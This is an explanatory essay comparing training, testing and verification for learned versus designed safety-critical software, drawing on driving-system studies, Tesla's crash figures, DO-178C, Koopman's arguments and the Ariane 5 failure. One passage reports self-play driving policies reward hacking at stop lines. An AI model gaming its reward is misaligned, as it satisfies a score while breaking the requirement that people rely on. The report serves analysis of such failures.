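# Can trial-and-error learning replace the verification of designed software?

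## What training, testing and verification each do

Software that steers a car or flies an aircraft can be designed or learned. People write out each step of a designed program so that it meets requirements they stated beforehand. A learned system gets its behaviour from the adjustment of a large set of numbers, called parameters, using recorded data or trials. A trial is one run of the system, simulated or real, whose outcome someone observes. Engineers have decades of practice in verification, which means checking designed software against its requirements. Now that learned systems drive cars, some people think enough trials can do the same job. Training, testing and verification overlap, and different trades use the words differently, so judging that claim requires some care with these terms.

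Two invented versions of a car's automatic braking function illustrate the differences between training, testing and verification. Engineers write the designed version from the requirement that the car stop for any person in its path. The learned version starts with random parameters, and its makers train it on ten million simulated encounters with people, vehicles and empty road. All figures given for either version are also invented.

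### From requirement to code

"Stop for any person in the path" is too vague to program. The engineers building the designed version would first break it into smaller requirements, such as recognising a person 40 metres ahead within a fifth of a second and commanding full braking whenever the time to impact falls below two seconds. They would then lay out the components, write the code for each, and write tests for each requirement. NASA's *SWE-052*, a handbook entry, requires project managers to keep two-way links between the requirements, components, code and tests, so that they can find any requirement without a test or code without a requirement.

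Verification checks that the software meets its requirements. NASA's *Appendix A. Definitions* summarizes verification as "you built it right" and validation as "you built the right thing". Engineers verify the designed version by confirming, through test, review, analysis or mathematical proof, that the car brakes fully whenever the time to impact drops below two seconds. They validate it by finding out whether a car that meets all its requirements serves people on real streets. They may well discover that nobody wrote a requirement for a person lying on the road.

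Writers use "validation" and "verification" differently. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) uses "validate" to mean showing that finished software functions close enough to its requirements, which is verification under NASA's short definitions.

### From trials to parameters

The makers of the learned version choose a scoring rule and a model structure, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable parameters. Nobody writes the braking rules. The simulator presents an encounter, the current parameters determine when the car brakes, and the scoring rule turns the outcome into a number. A training algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly towards behaviour that would have scored better. After ten million encounters, the makers freeze the parameters and install them. Training on recorded examples works in much the same way, except that the score is the gap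 between the model's answer and the recorded one.

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, describe this as an inductive method, where conventional development is deductive. They conclude that a learned model has no design specification. Engineers can design the training data, but they cannot design the parameters, and the three authors regard this as unavoidable, since the best models depend on more parameters than anyone could set by hand. (It is also much of the reason for using learned systems at all. Hardly anyone could write out in rules what a person looks like to a camera.)

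Training of this kind can produce a sensible response that nobody wrote. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a real counterpart to the invented braking function. The researchers trained one copy of a driving model by behaviour cloning, which means imitating demonstrated driving, and another through self-play, in which many simulated cars share a road and the training draws on how they interact. When a car ahead slowed to a halt, the imitator held its course and hit it from behind, while the self-play model slowed down early and steered around it. The researchers attribute the collision to how rarely the moments before such a stop appear in the imitator's training data. A single illustrated encounter is weak evidence, but the self-play model also scored 14.6 points higher than the imitator on HUGSIM, a separate driving benchmark.

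Software trained by trial and error can score well and still fail a requirement. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), researchers trained driving policies for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. A policy is the learned rule that turns what the car senses into what it does. The policies got through intersections without collisions in the team's constructed scenarios, and they almost always turned from the correct lane. But they disregarded stop signs, and at traffic-light stop lines they earned their score in a way the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking.

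Even without any such trick, a set of parameters can score well and still violate the requirement, because a score lets one kind of outcome make up for another. Suppose the makers of the braking function deduct 1,000 points for hitting a person and 1 point for braking when nobody is there. Over a million encounters, one set of parameters hits one person and brakes needlessly 1,000 times, for a total of minus 2,000. Another set hits nobody and brakes needlessly 5,000 times, for minus 5,000. Training would keep the first set, but an engineer checking against "stop for any person in its path" would reject it. The makers can raise the penalty for hitting a person, but they would still be deciding how many needless stops equal one collision, and the requirement includes no such tradeoff.

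Developers test whether the learned version has picked up something more general than its ten million encounters by using a held-out test set, which contains cases they keep out of training and use only to measure the result. Here it might be another 100,000 encounters from the same simulator. Kuwajima and colleagues point out a weakness in the usual practice of collecting one body of data and splitting it. Both parts come from the same source, and developers either don't know how those parts relate to the situations the system will meet in use or simply assume a resemblance.

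### Running a system to change it, and running it to judge it

Software testers faced a similar problem long before learned systems mattered. Musa and Ackerman define a failure as a run whose outputs do not conform to the requirements. They say system testing serves both to judge whether the software is good enough to pass on and to improve it by finding the inputs on which it fails and correcting the causes. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls testing for the first purpose operational testing and testing for the second debug testing, and adds that most techniques serve both purposes to some degree.

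Operational testing depends on an operational profile, which describes how often different situations occur in use. Kuwajima and colleagues give a small example for an image recogniser: 40 percent fine days, 30 percent fine nights, 20 percent rainy days and 10 percent rainy nights. An operational test of the braking function would draw encounters in those proportions and count how often the car fails to stop, without changing the function.

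The count gives an estimate of the failure rate, the probability of failure per encounter under that profile. In the notation of Frankl and colleagues, if Q(t) is the probability that use will present input t, then the failure rate θ is the sum of Q(t) over every input on which the system fails. Suppose the braking function fails in 1 of every 100,000 encounters on fine days, 2 on fine nights, 2 on rainy days and 20 on rainy nights. Its failure rate is then

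0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.4 per 100,000 encounters.

If the same car moves to a town where 50 percent of encounters happen on rainy nights, 10 percent on fine days and 20 percent in each of the other two conditions, its failure rate becomes 10.9, even though its software has not changed. A failure rate depends on both the system and the profile, so it means very little when quoted without the profile.

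A debug tester ignores the profile and chooses situations where failure seems likely. For the braking function, that might mean people in dark coats stepping out from behind vans on wet nights. Suppose this situation comes up once in a million ordinary encounters, the function always fails in it, and the tester guesses well enough to stage it in one test out of ten. Twenty debug tests then have an 88 percent chance of exposing the failure, compared with about 1 in 50,000 for twenty operational tests.

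The drawback of debug testing is that it doesn't estimate how often the car will fail in use. Two failures in twenty tries reflect the tester's skill at picking cases and need not be related to the failure rate in use. Frankl and colleagues also warn that debug testers can spend their effort on failures so rare in use that fixing them hardly matters. They still see debug testing as the only approach with some hope of improving the software further when failures in use are very rare. Showing that the software had improved would take an infeasible amount of operational testing.

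Training and testing both involve running the system and watching for failures, but they differ in what happens after a failure. Suppose that in a simulation, a child runs out from behind a parked van and the car hits her. In training, the algorithm registers a bad score and adjusts the parameters, which produces a different system. In an operational test, the tester records one failure and changes nothing, because the failure count is useful only if it describes the system that will go on the road. In a debug test, an engineer looks for the cause and changes the code.

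Training is therefore closest to debug testing, but they correct failures differently. An engineer who repairs the designed version has some explanation of what went wrong, and colleagues can read the changed lines. The repair may still cause new failures elsewhere, a possibility that Frankl and colleagues acknowledge but leave out of their models for simplicity. The training algorithm adjusts parameters without identifying the cause of the failure. Those parameters may also affect how the car responds to cyclists and to empty road, so improving its response to the child can change its response to something else. Both methods produce a new system that someone still has to judge.

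Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, observe that machine-learning researchers and software testers mean different things by "testing". The researchers test a model while creating it, both to estimate its accuracy and to improve it. Software testers test the behaviour of the whole system, including its reliability and robustness. Someone from one field who says that a driving system "has been tested on millions of cases" may be describing what someone from the other field would call development.

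In driving research, tools for training a policy can arrive before tools for evaluating it. The simulator PufferDrive is fast enough to make large-scale training of driving policies practical, but its makers designed it purely for training. It had no way to evaluate a policy against independent traffic until Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) built one in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. On 1,000 crowded scenarios, a policy trained by self-play scored 59.5 out of 100 among cars driven by the same kind of policy, 46.7 among cars that follow a simple car-following formula, and 38.8 among replayed recordings of real traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that such policies overfit to the opponents they trained with, but overfitting may not explain the whole drop. A rule-based planner, which had no training opponents, also fell from 29.1 in the same-policy traffic to 20.6 in the replayed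 traffic, so some of the trained policy's drop is probably due to replayed cars not reacting to anyone. Whatever the cause, nobody could have seen the drop from the training runs alone.

### What a clean test record leaves open

Either version of the braking function may still contain bugs after passing every test its testers can think of. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that one can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

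Dijkstra offered the remark as a corollary of an argument about a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2 to the power of 54 such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users need every one to be right because nobody knows in advance which few they will ask for. Testing a sample could miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate correctness while treating the mechanism as a black box, and that the only hope was to reason from its internal structure.

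"Never" is too strong if taken literally. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that a tester can in principle try every input to a function that has finitely many. A safety interlock with ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible states, and a technician could try them all in an afternoon. But no one will ever test the braking function on every camera image it could receive.

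Dijkstra's solution suits the designed version, because engineers laid out its structure so that they and others could reason about it. It is much harder to apply to the learned version. Engineers can inspect all of its parameters, but Kuwajima and colleagues describe the inner workings of neural networks as a black box, in the sense that people can observe the activity inside without understanding what it means.

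Musa and Ackerman proposed measuring how often software fails rather than trying to show that it has no bugs, which can be done without examining its internals. With enough testing under the right usage profile, they argued, an engineer can state with a chosen level of confidence that the software has, for example, at least a 99.5 percent chance of running for 1,000 processor hours without failure. The same method could apply to a learned system, provided the system stays fixed, the profile is right and the required failure rate is not so low that demonstrating it would take too many trials.

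Some people think a learned system deserves the same confidence as designed software that has passed verification, provided it has improved over enough trials and then performs well enough in new ones. Others think trials are evidence only about the situations that came up in them, and that confidence about any other situation has to come from stated requirements and an understanding of how the system works.

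## The view that enough trials can replace verification

Verification needs a requirement to check against, and the case for relying on trials starts with tasks for which nobody has managed to write one. Its best-known sources are the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton and, for cars, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk, though none of them quite claims that trials can replace verification.

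### Tasks that nobody can specify

The braking function has to stop the car for people, so verifying it in full would require a definition of a person that a computer could apply to a camera image. A definition by height and outline would miss a child half hidden by a parked car, and it might include a life-size figure in a bus advertisement. Engineers could keep adding exceptions for years. But they can easily tell whether a picture has a person in it, and they can train and score a model on a very large number of such judgements.

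Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work for five years, named this way of making programs "Software 2.0" in a 2017 essay. Willison (2025) quotes his restatement of the idea, which describes training as a search through possible programs for one that does well on a stated objective. The method works best on tasks a system can practise, which means people must be able to reset the task, run a great many attempts, and reward each attempt automatically. In a longer version of the restatement, reposted by xskill, Karpathy says that Software 1.0 easily automates what people can specify, while Software 2.0 easily automates what they can verify.

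Karpathy uses "verify" to mean scoring an attempt, which is much less than checking a system against its requirements. A simulated street meets his three conditions, but a real street fails the first, because nobody can reset it after a car hits a child. He also concedes that where people can't score a task, success depends on hoping that the learning generalises, or on weaker methods such as imitation. His claim is about which tasks machines will learn to do well, which is not the question a safety regulator has to answer.

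Sutton (2001), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), made a related argument 16 years earlier in *Verification, The Key to AI*. He holds that an AI system can build up and keep knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. His main example is chess. Many early programmers wrote rules for which moves suit which positions, but there were too many kinds of position, and each new rule interacted unexpectedly with the old ones. Programs that searched ahead and judged each move by the positions it led to outperformed these rule-based programs. Even Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, used a method of scoring positions that people had designed, whereas the backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own.

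Sutton concludes that if people have to find and correct a system's errors, the system can never grow beyond what people can monitor and understand. Checking is much harder than it looks. In a note from the previous day, Sutton (2001) points out that "there is a book on the table" is easy to say, but even a small part of checking it involves the sight and feel of picking the book up.

Sutton's essay makes a strong argument about upkeep, since no team of reviewers could go through everything a driving system has learned about streets. But a backgammon program can check itself because the rules of backgammon determine who has won, while the braking function has only the scoring rule its makers chose. If that rule gives too little weight to people lying on the road, the system will pass its own checks while making the same mistake. The essay explains how a system might correct itself, but not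 how outsiders could tell whether the corrections were right.

### Counting crashes instead of reviewing documents

Much of the evidence from a verification programme concerns how people built the software, such as links from requirements to tests, minutes of reviews and lists of closed faults. But passengers care whether the car crashes, and a developer with perfect records could still produce a dangerous car. Supporters of trials therefore propose counting crashes.

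Tesla does this on a large scale. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while a human driver watches and takes over when necessary. According to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, cars with FSD engaged had 1,579 major collisions (those that set off an airbag or another restraint) in 9.48 billion miles over twelve months in North America. That is one per 6.0 million miles, compared with one per 2.0 million for Teslas that people drove by hand with active safety features. Tesla calls the improvement "clear and undeniable". The company also used crash counts to support its application for EU-wide approval. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the application cited 63 million miles of European driving, over which cars using FSD had 4.1 times fewer crashes than hand-driven Teslas.

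With 1,579 collisions, chance alone would shift the rate by only about 5 percent either way, but it is less clear what the rate measures. Tesla uses a fairly strict rule, counting a collision against FSD if the system was active at any moment in the five seconds before it, even if the driver had since taken over. But the count can't include crashes that attentive drivers prevented, so the rate describes the car and driver together. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and they may choose easier roads.

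Miles driven without a human supervisor would give more direct evidence, but Tesla has far fewer of them. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, with no injuries. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance and would have struck a pedestrian or cyclist slightly more than 0.5 times. If the estimate of 9.1 is right, human drivers would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of avoiding every injury crash, so luck is a poor explanation. The record shows very little about the danger to pedestrians and cyclists, because a fleet as dangerous to them as human drivers would have had a better than even chance of hitting none.

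Even the injury comparison depends on the human drivers using similar roads. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) describes a service that stays within designated zones, mainly uses low-speed routes and mostly avoids highways and the more complex parts of cities.

### Ten billion miles

Designers can write requirements only for situations they think of, but a large fleet also encounters the ones they missed. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation on the road, each occurring once in 100 million miles. No single kind seems worth a requirement, yet a car would meet one of them every 10,000 miles. A fleet that drives 29 million miles a day, as cars using FSD did in the spring of 2026, would meet each kind about twice a week, and about 100 times over 10 billion miles.

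Musk gave a reason of this sort in January 2026, when he wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity" (many situations that are each rare but together common), as Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk* reported. He made the remark during an argument over whether the chip maker Nvidia could catch up in self-driving, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). A high mileage requirement favours the company with the most cars on the road.

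In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) expected worldwide regulatory approval to require about 6 billion miles (10 billion kilometres). That figure was a guess about what would satisfy regulators, whereas the 2026 figure is a guess about how much data the system needs to learn from. He showed no calculation for either. The long tail explains why the number should be large, but not why it should be ten billion rather than one billion or a hundred billion. The 2016 plan also promised "extensive internal validation" of every release, so Musk was not then proposing to rely on mileage alone.

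Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles that spring, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), but Carscoops noted that customers still had no unsupervised version. In the autumn, Tesla named the second quarter of 2027 as a possible date for customers' cars to drive without supervision, and then only inside its Robotaxi zones. But on 3 December, Musk told shareholders he was 99 percent confident that the unsupervised system would work "everywhere on Earth next year", as Ehsan reported in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (2026). This history suggests that a mileage total is a poor way to tell when a learned system is safe enough, though it doesn't refute the idea that more driving makes the system safer.

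A total also combines miles driven by different systems. By late November the count stood at 18 billion miles, and Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* notes that it covers years of supervised driving by old and new versions. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reported that Tesla began releasing version 15 on 21 November and described it as an upgrade to every part of the driving network. Version 15 therefore drove hardly any of the 18 billion miles. The earlier miles may have helped to train it, but they give almost no direct measurement of how often it fails.

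### What 10,000 held-out cases can establish

For a system that stays fixed, supporters of trials can appeal to a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the makers of the braking function freeze it, run it on n fresh cases and find that it gets a share p̂ of them wrong. Its true error rate p is the share it would get wrong over an endless supply of such cases. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound in 1963 from which it follows that, for any margin ε,

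P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The left side is the chance that the measured rate misses the true rate by ε or more. For 95 percent confidence, the makers set the right side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)).

With 10,000 cases, the margin of error is √(3.689 / 20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the function gets 200 of the 10,000 cases wrong, its makers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is between about 0.6 and 3.4 percent.

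Like the measurements Musa and Ackerman proposed, this one doesn't depend on how the system works. The makers only need a way to mark each case right or wrong, so they can measure how often a model fails to recognise a person even if they can't write a complete definition of one.

In return, the makers must draw each case independently from the operational profile that the system will meet in use, and they must mark it correctly. They must also keep the cases out of every decision about the system, since reusing a test set weakens the guarantee. Independence is easy to lose. If the 10,000 cases are camera images from 100 drives, and the 100 images from each drive are nearly identical, the makers have something closer to 100 independent cases. With 100 cases, the margin is 13.6 points.

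A margin of 1.4 points is also useless for failures that happen once in a million cases. Even if the function gets all 10,000 cases right, the formula allows a true error rate of up to 1.36 percent, or 13,600 in a million. Sharper formulas exist for records without failures, but none can use 10,000 cases to rule out a failure rate of one in a million, because a system with that rate has a 99 percent chance of getting them all right. Halving Hoeffding's margin takes four times as many cases, so a margin of one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion.

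### Systems that have to work the first time

In online debates about AI safety, some people have extended the argument for trials to systems that nobody can test under real conditions, such as defence against nuclear missiles. The defence has to work in the first real attack, but engineers can simulate attacks beforehand, see which missiles get through, change the design and run the simulation again. These people argue that repeated simulation is the only sensible way to develop such a system, and that formal verification (by mathematical proof) is of little use for it.

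One reply in the same debate was that simulation is a good way to get something right the first time, and that other techniques could help too. The person replying had not proposed formal verification either, so the two sides were closer than they first appeared. Simulation seems necessary for developing a missile defence, but that doesn't make success in simulation enough reason to trust one. Simulated attacks contain only the decoys and flight paths that people put into them, so they can't reveal an unfamiliar decoy the way a fleet of cars reveals an unfamiliar road. The United States has also fired real interceptors at target missiles, which would be a waste of money if simulation were enough. Engineers can also check the guidance code against its requirements while they use simulation to improve the overall design.

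### Driving tests and drug trials

Society already trusts people and medicines based on trials. An examiner licenses a new driver after watching less than an hour of driving, without examining how the driver's brain works. Regulators approve medicines that have done well in trials, even when nobody fully understands how they work, as with lithium, a long-standing treatment for bipolar disorder. Supporters of trials ask why a learned system with far more driving experience than any person should have to meet a stricter standard.

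The driving test can be short because the examiner already knows so much about people. The candidate has spent years around streets, recognises a child in any costume, and doesn't want to hurt anyone. Millions of people have passed similar tests, and their later crash records show roughly how well a pass predicts safe driving. Most importantly, human abilities tend to occur together in familiar ways, so someone who gets through an intersection safely and turns from the correct lane almost certainly knows what a stop sign is for. The self-play policies trained for Tartu could do both but disregarded stop signs, so an examiner who made the same assumption about them would have been badly wrong. A fault in a learned system is also present in every car that runs the same version, while a bad driver who passes the test endangers only the people near one car.

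Medicine is a better comparison, because a drug trial does measure outcomes without requiring an explanation. It is slower than the practice Karpathy has in mind. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. The regulator brings background knowledge here too. People's livers and hearts are much alike, pharmacologists know how drugs commonly damage them, and laboratory studies look for that damage before the large trials begin. The manufacturer must then show that the pills it sells match the ones it tested, which is a kind of verification. A driving system that changes with each release lacks that continuity between the tested product and the one sold.

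Drug trials also usually assign patients at random to the drug or an alternative, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start. Tesla's comparison does not assign FSD to journeys at random. Even good drug trials can miss rare harms. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74 percent chance of seeing no such reaction. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, and they sometimes withdraw a drug that passed its trials.

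## The view that tests only check a design process

*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) says that flight-critical software on an airliner must have less than a one in a billion chance of failing in any hour of flight. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate that figure by running the software before the first passengers board. Manufacturers still test it heavily. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of driverless cars, argues that such tests only check the design process, which leaves little room for trials to replace verification.

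### Koopman's argument

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, the abstract of a keynote talk, Koopman (2017) argues that software safety standards emphasise a high-quality development process because testing for long enough is impractical. Testing then "validates process execution rather than directly validating dependability". Koopman wrote more bluntly in a LinkedIn post that "we don't test to assure safety".

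Suppose the reviews of a designed braking function should have caught nearly every fault, but the final tests find forty. On Koopman's account, the failures show that the reviews went badly, which casts doubt on the code the tests didn't reach, because the same reviewers approved it. Someone who relies on trials would fix the forty faults and run the tests again, but the untested code would still be in doubt. Likewise, a clean result supports confidence in all the other work that went into the code, as well as in the behavior tested.

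If a test is a check on the design work, it loses much of its meaning when nobody did any. In the LinkedIn post, Koopman says that training automates the detailed design and implementation, which leaves people "testing to see how it turned out". He adds that training removes a safeguard, because good engineers push back on requirements that seem ambiguous or likely to have bad results. A programmer who has to define "person in the path" may well ask about someone lying on the road. People who train the system instead can raise the same question when they choose a scoring rule, but they never have to work through the details that would prompt it.

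In the keynote abstract, Koopman says it is well known that testing alone can't assure safety. But on a slide from *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025), he calls arguing for safety through brute-force testing "a pervasive narrative".

### From a requirement to a test

Engineers often draw the development process as a V. Going down the left arm, they break the requirements for the whole system into requirements for its parts. At the bottom, they write the code. Going up the right arm, they test the parts, then larger assemblies, then the whole system, checking each against the requirements at the same height on the left.

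DO-178C, a particularly strict standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets out how developers can show regulators that aircraft software is fit to fly. Software gets a level from A to E according to how much harm its failure could do, and Level A covers software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. The standard doesn't apply to cars, but the designed braking function can illustrate how the standard's Level A steps fit together.

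The engineers begin with a high-level requirement, such as commanding full braking whenever the time to impact falls below two seconds. From this they write low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them alone. These might require the software to divide the distance to the obstacle by the closing speed, treat a closing speed of zero or less as no impact, and brake if the result is below 2.0, provided the sensor reading is valid and the car is moving forward. The programmer turns this into perhaps a dozen lines of code and records which requirement each line serves. Another engineer checks the code against the requirements.

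The testers then write tests from the requirements. They try times to impact of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds, a closing speed of zero (to confirm that the program doesn't divide by it), and a sensor reading outside its permitted range. They link each test to the requirement it checks.

Finally, the testers measure structural coverage by recording which parts of the code ran during those tests. At Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The braking decision has three conditions: the time to impact is short, the reading is valid, and the car is moving forward. There are eight possible combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough. In one, all three conditions hold and the car brakes. In each of the other three, a different condition fails and the car doesn't brake.

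Coverage can reveal problems even when every test passes. Suppose the coverage record shows that four lines never ran during the tests. A programmer copied them from a parking program, and they turn off braking below 10 km/h. No requirement calls for them, so the engineers must either delete them or justify them with a new requirement and test. They should also ask how the lines got through review.

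Under DO-178C, the software level determines how much checking the developers must do. The standard specifically rules out treating the level as a failure rate, and the checking does not produce one.

### The missing links

The trained braking function has some of these links but lacks the ones in the middle.

| Link | Designed version | Trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to design | Engineers split the requirement into smaller ones | Makers choose encounters and a scoring rule |
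| Design to implementation | Each low-level requirement leads to particular lines | No requirement leads to particular parameters |
| Implementation back to requirement | Every line has a stated purpose | Nobody can state the purpose of a given parameter |
| Requirement to test | Testers try 1.9 and 2.1 seconds | Testers can try the same cases |
| Structural coverage | Reveals lines that no test reached | One camera image runs nearly all the code |

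*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the same gap. Developers can trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but typically not to the parts of the learned system that meet it. They can therefore show that individual examples are covered, but not that the system meets the requirement in general.

This changes how much an engineer can learn from a passed test. In the designed version, an engineer can learn a great deal from tests at 1.9 and 2.1 seconds, because the code contains a single comparison with 2.0 and the same line handles 1.5 and 0.3 seconds. The trained version might pass both tests with a man in a blue coat on a dry road, but nobody could point to anything in the parameters that guarantees the same response at 1.5 seconds to a woman in a red coat. Koopman's keynote makes the more general point that, after training, engineers usually know what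 a learned component will do with inputs it has seen, but have to test it on at least some others to find out.

A trained system can also pass a test for a bad reason. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an image classifier that appeared to tell bears from dogs but relied heavily on snow in the background. If the classifier had been designed, an engineer could have read the code to see what its decisions depended on. In *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2018) propose building in points where engineers can observe a learned system's intermediate results and check whether a vehicle passes "the right tests for the right reason".

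Structural coverage is almost useless as a measure of how well a neural network has been tested. A typical network applies the same multiplications and additions to every image, so the first test image runs nearly every line of the program. Those lines are designed software, and engineers can verify them under DO-178C, but the behaviour that matters depends on the parameters, which are data.

Verified code can do serious damage when it runs on bad data. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls that the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file in July 2024 and disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. By her paraphrase, the company initially concluded that it had validated the code in February and had now released only data. A trained network is an extreme case, since its program can be short while its parameters number in the millions or billions.

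If engineers raise the braking threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 seconds, they can also use the links to find which lines of code and tests the change affects. Retraining a learned system, however, can alter its response to any input. A mailing-list post by Koopman (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) lists software updates among the reasons to doubt safety claims based on past driving, because every update may invalidate the earlier experience.

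Shaw reports that Koopman made a slightly different argument in an April 2026 seminar, where he said that machine learning breaks the V model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. This seems weaker than his argument about tracing. A frozen network can give the same answer every time it receives the same image, but engineers still wouldn't know which parameters served which requirement.

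The National Academies report describes a set of training examples as the specification of a learned component, so one could argue that the training data is the requirement. But the report adds that this specification will always be incomplete, and that safety depends on assuming the component will respond to inputs between the examples in a suitably intermediate way. The report favors adapting the V model to learned components instead of abandoning it, and some avionics researchers are working on similar adaptations.

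### Perfection instead of a small failure rate

Zhao and colleagues report computer scientist John Rushby's explanation of how the process behind avionics software can support a claim about failures even if it doesn't yield a failure rate. Rushby sees traditional software assurance, including the work under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, as building evidence that the software may be perfect. "Perfect" here means only that the software will never fail in a particular operating environment, however long it runs.

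Rushby's reading fits what reviewers do. An engineer who reads a dozen lines of braking code and finds no faults has some reason to believe there are none, but no particular reason to believe that the code fails once in a billion hours rather than once in a million.

A claim of perfection also has an advantage over a claim about the failure rate, because it doesn't become harder to support as the system gets more use. Suppose a safety system has a probability p of failing each time it has to act, which engineers call a demand, and failures on different demands are independent. Its chance of surviving N demands is (1 − p)^N. For 99 percent confidence that it will survive all of them, p must satisfy

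(1 − p)^N ≥ 0.99, or approximately p ≤ 0.01 / N.

Zhao and colleagues calculate that a system needs a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 if it will face 100 demands in its lifetime, about 1 in 100,000 if it will face 1,000, and about 1 in a million if it will face 10,000. If the braking function ran in 100,000 cars, each with 10,000 encounters over its life, it would face a billion demands and need a failure probability of about 1 in 100 billion. But an engineer who is 99 percent confident that the function is perfect can be at least 99 percent confident that it will survive any of these numbers of demands.

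That confidence has to come from somewhere, and trials can supply surprisingly little of it. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who states two beliefs before testing: the probability θ that the system is perfect, and the probability x that its failure probability is at least some value y. The remaining probability covers failure rates between zero and y. After n demands without a failure, the lowest confidence in perfection consistent with those beliefs works out as

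θ / (1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ).

Suppose the assessor is initially 50 percent confident that the system is perfect and sees a 10 percent chance that its failure rate is at least one in 10,000 demands. After 100,000 clean demands, her guaranteed confidence in perfection has risen to only about 56 percent, and more clean demands would not raise it further. The trials have almost eliminated the larger failure rates, but her stated beliefs are consistent with the other 40 percent of the probability belonging to failure rates too small for the trials ever to expose.

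Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of result too conservative to be useful, and they invite the assessor to rule out any beliefs she finds unreasonable before she sees the test results. That can raise the figure, but it requires more judgement about the system. For the designed version, she can base that judgement on the requirements and the code.

### Whether a neural network could be perfect

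Zhao and colleagues have in mind systems simple enough that their designers "had a chance of 'getting it right'". An emergency shutdown system for a reactor might qualify if it only has to compare a few measurements with fixed limits. A large neural network that recognises people in camera images seems to have no chance of qualifying. According to the National Academies, perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect". Some images are ambiguous, training data has gaps and mislabelled examples, and training tends to favour common cases over rare ones.

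Learning alone doesn't rule out perfection, though. A small network could learn the rule for the ten-switch safety interlock, and a technician could check its answer in every state. If every answer were right, the network would be perfect in the relevant sense, even if nobody understood its parameters. Researchers can also prove some properties of small networks. The vision network is a problem because it combines an enormous range of inputs with no complete definition of the right answer, and it has no readable design to make up for either.

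Large designed programs have some of the same trouble. A hand-written program for driving through a city would be too complicated for anyone to be confident that it was perfect, however carefully its engineers traced the requirements. Rushby's reading therefore favours simple software over complicated software at least as much as it favours designed over learned software. *Test-centric safety assurance (2022)*, the outline of a talk on autonomous vehicles, lists "probably perfect" arguments among schemes that won't work as their users hope. Some engineers instead pair a complicated system with a simple one that can stop it.

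### Verified software with the wrong requirements

The most serious objection to relying on the design process is that software can meet every requirement and still cause a disaster. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, implicitly assumes that a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. One of their counterexamples is a driving system whose makers programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a safety recall.

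The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is a costlier example. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to two identical inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's position and motion. The units ran software largely reused from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the units before lift-off and served no purpose afterwards, but kept running for the first part of the flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement.

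That routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers had protected four of seven such conversions against overflow. They left this one unprotected because they believed the number could never get that large, which was true of Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the conversion failed in both units. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, so both did. The rocket's main computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

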